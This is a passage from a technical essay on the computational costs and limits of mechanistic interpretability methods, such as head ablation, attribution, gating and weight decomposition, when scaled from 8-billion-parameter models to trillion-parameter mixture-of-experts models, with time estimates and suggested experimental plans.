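The Gemma sweep took about 185 times the time budgeted for a model eight times larger. Gemma has 104 heads, so the sweep needed only 1,040 evaluations, but each took about half an hour. An experimenter should therefore time one evaluation before planning a sweep. Cutting the number of test prompts may save more time than changing the method.

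The savings are also much smaller than the factor of 340 between a head sweep and attribution in the budget, partly because the gradient method still includes some interventions. Computing a gradient also took longer than an ordinary evaluation, but the extra time was small compared with the time saved by avoiding thousands of evaluations.

### Limits that more hardware removes

The number of units is the simplest case, because an experimenter can divide a sweep among the available GPUs. Memory for gradients is similarly simple. A backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, which in Llama-3.1-8B are roughly 65,000 numbers per token in each layer. At 16 bits per number, the activations for a 256-token prompt take about 1 GB, in addition to 16 GB for the model's weights. The translation study found that gradients needed more memory than ordinary evaluation, even with smaller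 batches.

A program can also save memory by storing only the input to each layer and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. This shrinks the stored activations from 1 GB to about 67 MB per prompt, but adds roughly one forward pass, which raises the compute for attribution from three forward-equivalents per prompt to four.

Every method takes longer when outputs are long. If each prompt includes a 10,000-token solution, the head sweep takes about five days instead of 2.9 hours, and attention adds about a sixth to that. These times are for a fixed text. Letting the ablated model write its own solution takes much longer, because it has to produce the tokens one after another.

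The choice between these tests depends on more than hardware. Suppose ablating a head makes the model more likely to make a mistake at step 3 of a solution. When the experimenter supplies the original text, the model sees the correct step 3 regardless of what it would have written, so later steps may look unaffected. When the model writes freely, the solutions with and without the ablation soon diverge and comparing them token by token is no longer meaningful, so the experimenter has to compare final answers over many samples.

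Sparse features and weight pieces have to be trained before any search can begin. Cao and colleagues used 2 billion tokens to decompose one matrix in Qwen-3-8B. Under the budget's assumptions, a full forward pass over that much text takes about 22 hours, although a single pass could supply activations for several matrices. The 36,864 pieces contain about 300 million numbers, compared with 17 million in the matrix itself. If each of the 224 attention and MLP matrices in Llama-3.1-8B were split into as many pieces, the pieces would contain 97 billion numbers in total, 12 times as many as the model. A large organisation could store and train that many, but nobody has shown that the method would still work at that scale.

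### Limits that grow faster than hardware

The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of units. With 16,384 sparse features in each of 32 layers, there are about 133 billion possible connections between features in different layers. Yin and colleagues point out that learning a mask takes one parameter per possible connection. A common optimiser keeps four numbers per parameter during training, and storing them would take 2.1 terabytes here.

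Choosing the features first avoids most of this computation. If a search keeps 500 features, that leaves at most 124,750 pairs. But the experimenter can no longer find connections that run through a discarded feature.

CircuitLasso, the regression method from Yin and colleagues, avoids backward passes, but its cost also grows with the number of pairs of places it covers in the model. For a model with S layers, L places and an MLP that is f times as wide as the residual stream, their analysis favours regression over EAP-IG when the prompt length n satisfies

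$$n > \frac{L(L-1)}{24\,S\,(2+f)\,\sqrt{\epsilon}}$$

and n is also much smaller than the width of the stream. Here ε is the error allowed in the regression. For Llama-3.1-8B, covering every attention and MLP output gives L = 64, and f is 3.5. With ε at 0.0001, regression is cheaper for prompts longer than about 95 tokens. Covering only five layers lowers the threshold to about two tokens. The formula leaves out constant factors, so these are rough figures. It also counts just two forward passes and one backward pass for EAP-IG, which doesn't include the repeated passes needed to average gradients. The real threshold may be lower.

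The number of possible interactions between heads grows even faster, because each additional head doubles the number of sets to test. A thousandfold increase in computing power would therefore let an exhaustive search cover only about ten more heads.

### Limits that hardware doesn't address

More GPUs can't solve some problems. The most basic is lack of access to the weights, since nobody can ablate a head in a model they can reach only through a company's interface. Outsiders have to study open-weight models and hope the results carry over, or ask the developer to run the experiment.

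Attribution can also miss the effect of a change in expert routing. Suppose a router scores expert A at 2.0 and expert B at 1.9 and sends the token to A. If removing a head lowers A's score by 0.2, the token goes to B instead. A gradient measures the effect of small changes while the token still goes to A, so attribution misses the effect of the switch, but an ablation captures it. The experimenter can then repeat the ablation with the original routing held fixed. The difference between the two results shows how much of the damage came from sending tokens to different experts.

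Routing also reduces the data available for each component. If a layer sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, an average expert processes 8,000 of the 256,000 tokens in the budget. An expert that handles rare inputs may process only a few dozen. Running more text through the model solves this part of the problem, so more hardware helps here.

Someone then has to explain what the search found. VPD, the weight decomposition from Bushnaq and colleagues, used 9,972 pieces for a model with 67 million parameters. A person who spent five minutes on each piece would need 831 hours, or about 21 working weeks. Language models can write the descriptions much faster, but those descriptions also need testing.

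### From Chinchilla to trillion-parameter models

An early study of a large model ran into this last problem. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studies how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, specifically how it gets from the correct answer text to the matching letter. The researchers measured each component's direct effect on the answer, examined attention patterns and used activation patching. All three techniques worked at this size and identified a small set of attention heads and MLPs that produce the answer.

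Explaining the heads was harder. On ordinary questions, compressing the queries, keys and values of the heads that select the correct letter into much smaller spaces didn't hurt performance. The compressed queries and keys seemed to represent an item's place in a list, such as "third option". But this explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did on a wider range of questions, including some with random labels in place of the usual letters. So by 2023 it was feasible to find important components in a 70-billion-parameter model, but not yet to fully explain one narrow skill.

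There are few larger published examples. Qin and colleagues ablated individual neurons in another 70-billion-parameter model in 2025. Anthropic has traced circuits in Claude, but it doesn't publish the model's size. Most of the newer methods have results only on much smaller models.

| Method | Unit | What the experimenter supplies | Passes | Largest model reported | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
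| Ablation or patching | Any | Text and a measure; contrast pairs for patching | One per unit per prompt | Chinchilla, 70B | Misses redundant components |
| ACDC | Edges | Contrast pairs | One per edge per prompt | Pythia, 1.4B | Depends on threshold and order |
| Attribution | Any | Text and a measure; contrast pairs optional | Two or three per prompt | Pythia, 12B | Misses saturated or cancelling effects |
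| Edge Pruning | Edges | Contrast pairs | Thousands of training steps | CodeLlama, 13B | Finds different masks from different starts |
| Head gating | Heads | Prompts with target text | About 1,500 updates per seed | Gemma 2, 9B | Roles change with the seed |
| Grouping by activity | Neurons or heads | Varied text | One per prompt | Qwen2.5, 7B | Groups may have no shared function |
| Grouping by influence | Neurons | Varied text | Two per prompt | Llama 3.1, 8B | Misses components that rarely rank highly |
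| CircuitLasso | Any | Text | One per prompt, then a regression | 9B | Treats correlation as influence |
| Feature circuits | Sparse features | Text, a measure and trained autoencoders | Tens per prompt | Gemma 2, 9B | Leaves out what the autoencoders miss |
| Weight decomposition | Rank-one pieces | Text | A long training run | 67M whole; one matrix at 8B | Pieces may not hold up under other removals |

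This table counts forward and backward passes separately. The methods' failures are a better basis for choosing one than any ranking, because rankings change from test to test, as EAP-IG's did between MIB and the copying task.

Current open-weight models are far larger than anything in the table. Mistral Large 4, from October 2026, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, 15 times as many as Chinchilla. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights alone take up 2.1 terabytes, so storing them requires at least 27 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. The published results are therefore weak evidence of how reliable most of these methods would be on such a model.

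### With a dataset and an 8-billion-parameter model

At this size, an experimenter can combine methods. A sensible plan starts with attribution for every head and neuron, taking absolute values before adding scores across positions, which takes about half a minute. Ablating the top 500 components one at a time takes another hour and a half and catches most overestimates. It's also worth ablating every head, whatever its attribution score, because this takes only three hours and catches heads that attribution wrongly scored near zero.

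The next step is gating with at least ten seeds, mainly to find heads that can replace one another. If removing a head alone does little damage, but the head facilitates the task in several fits, it probably has a substitute. The experimenter can look for the substitute among heads that tend to facilitate the task when this one doesn't, then remove both together. A head is much safer to name if removing it alone does clear damage and it facilitates the task in every fit.

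The final set needs testing on 1,000 new prompts, both with the set removed and with only the set active, using 100 random sets for comparison. These tests take about 34 minutes. The whole plan takes around nine hours on one GPU with eight prompts per gating batch. If the task allows contrast pairs, the attribution step should use them because they make its scores more specific.

Gating covers only heads, so finding redundant neurons requires a different method. One option is to remove groups of neurons from the middle of the attribution ranking and check whether removing any group does more damage than removing its members separately. A mask over all the neurons would allow a more thorough search, but with 458,752 gates it would need a control fitted to shuffled weights.

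### With no task in mind

The best-supported choice here is to group neurons by their influence on predictions, as Shilov and colleagues did. Grouping by activity alone takes about a third of the compute, but its groups are less likely to pass an ablation test. Computing the influence scores for ten million prompts of 256 tokens would take about three and a half days on one GPU. A first attempt with one million prompts would take under nine hours.

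Testing the groups can take longer than finding them. Comparing 1,000 groups with 100 random sets each, on 1,000 prompts, would take about 12 days. It is faster to remove each group once, which takes less than three hours in total, and then run the random comparisons only for groups whose removal does noticeable damage. If 200 groups remain, the comparisons take about two and a half days.

Removing a group that affects only 1% of predictions may have little average effect on general text, so each group also needs a test on new prompts where its neurons rank highly. The random sets used for comparison should come from the same layers and be tested on the same prompts. Reading a group's examples before running these tests is a poor use of time, because people can find a plausible theme in almost any group.

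Weight decomposition also works without a task, but for now it suits small models, or a question about one matrix in a larger one.

### With a very large mixture-of-experts model

For a model with around a trillion parameters, the experimenter should begin with a narrow question and coarse units. Suppose such a model uses 40 billion parameters on each token and has 60 layers with 256 experts each. One run over the 1,000 prompts would take 51 seconds of GPU time. Removing each of the 15,360 experts in turn would take about nine days of GPU time, or seven hours on 32 GPUs if they run as efficiently as one. The model might have 48 million neurons, and removing each of those in turn would take nearly 80 years of GPU time.

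Attribution would need under three minutes of computation, but the backward pass has to fit in memory across all the GPUs, and many systems built for running large models don't support backward passes. Ablation needs only forward passes, so it may be the easier way to test experts and heads. Storing the weights at too low a precision to make the model fit can erase small effects, as it did in GPT-2.

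Expert ablations need controls from the same layer that handle a similar share of tokens. Removing an expert that handles 10% of tokens will usually do more damage than removing one that handles 0.1%, regardless of their functions. Grouping heads by their activity is a risky starting point here, given Xu's failure with OLMoE.

Researchers should run each important ablation twice, once with the original routing held fixed and once with the routers free to respond. If a head matters only when the routers are free, its role is probably to influence which experts process the text. Researchers should then find the tokens whose experts changed and restore their original routing a few layers at a time until the damage disappears.
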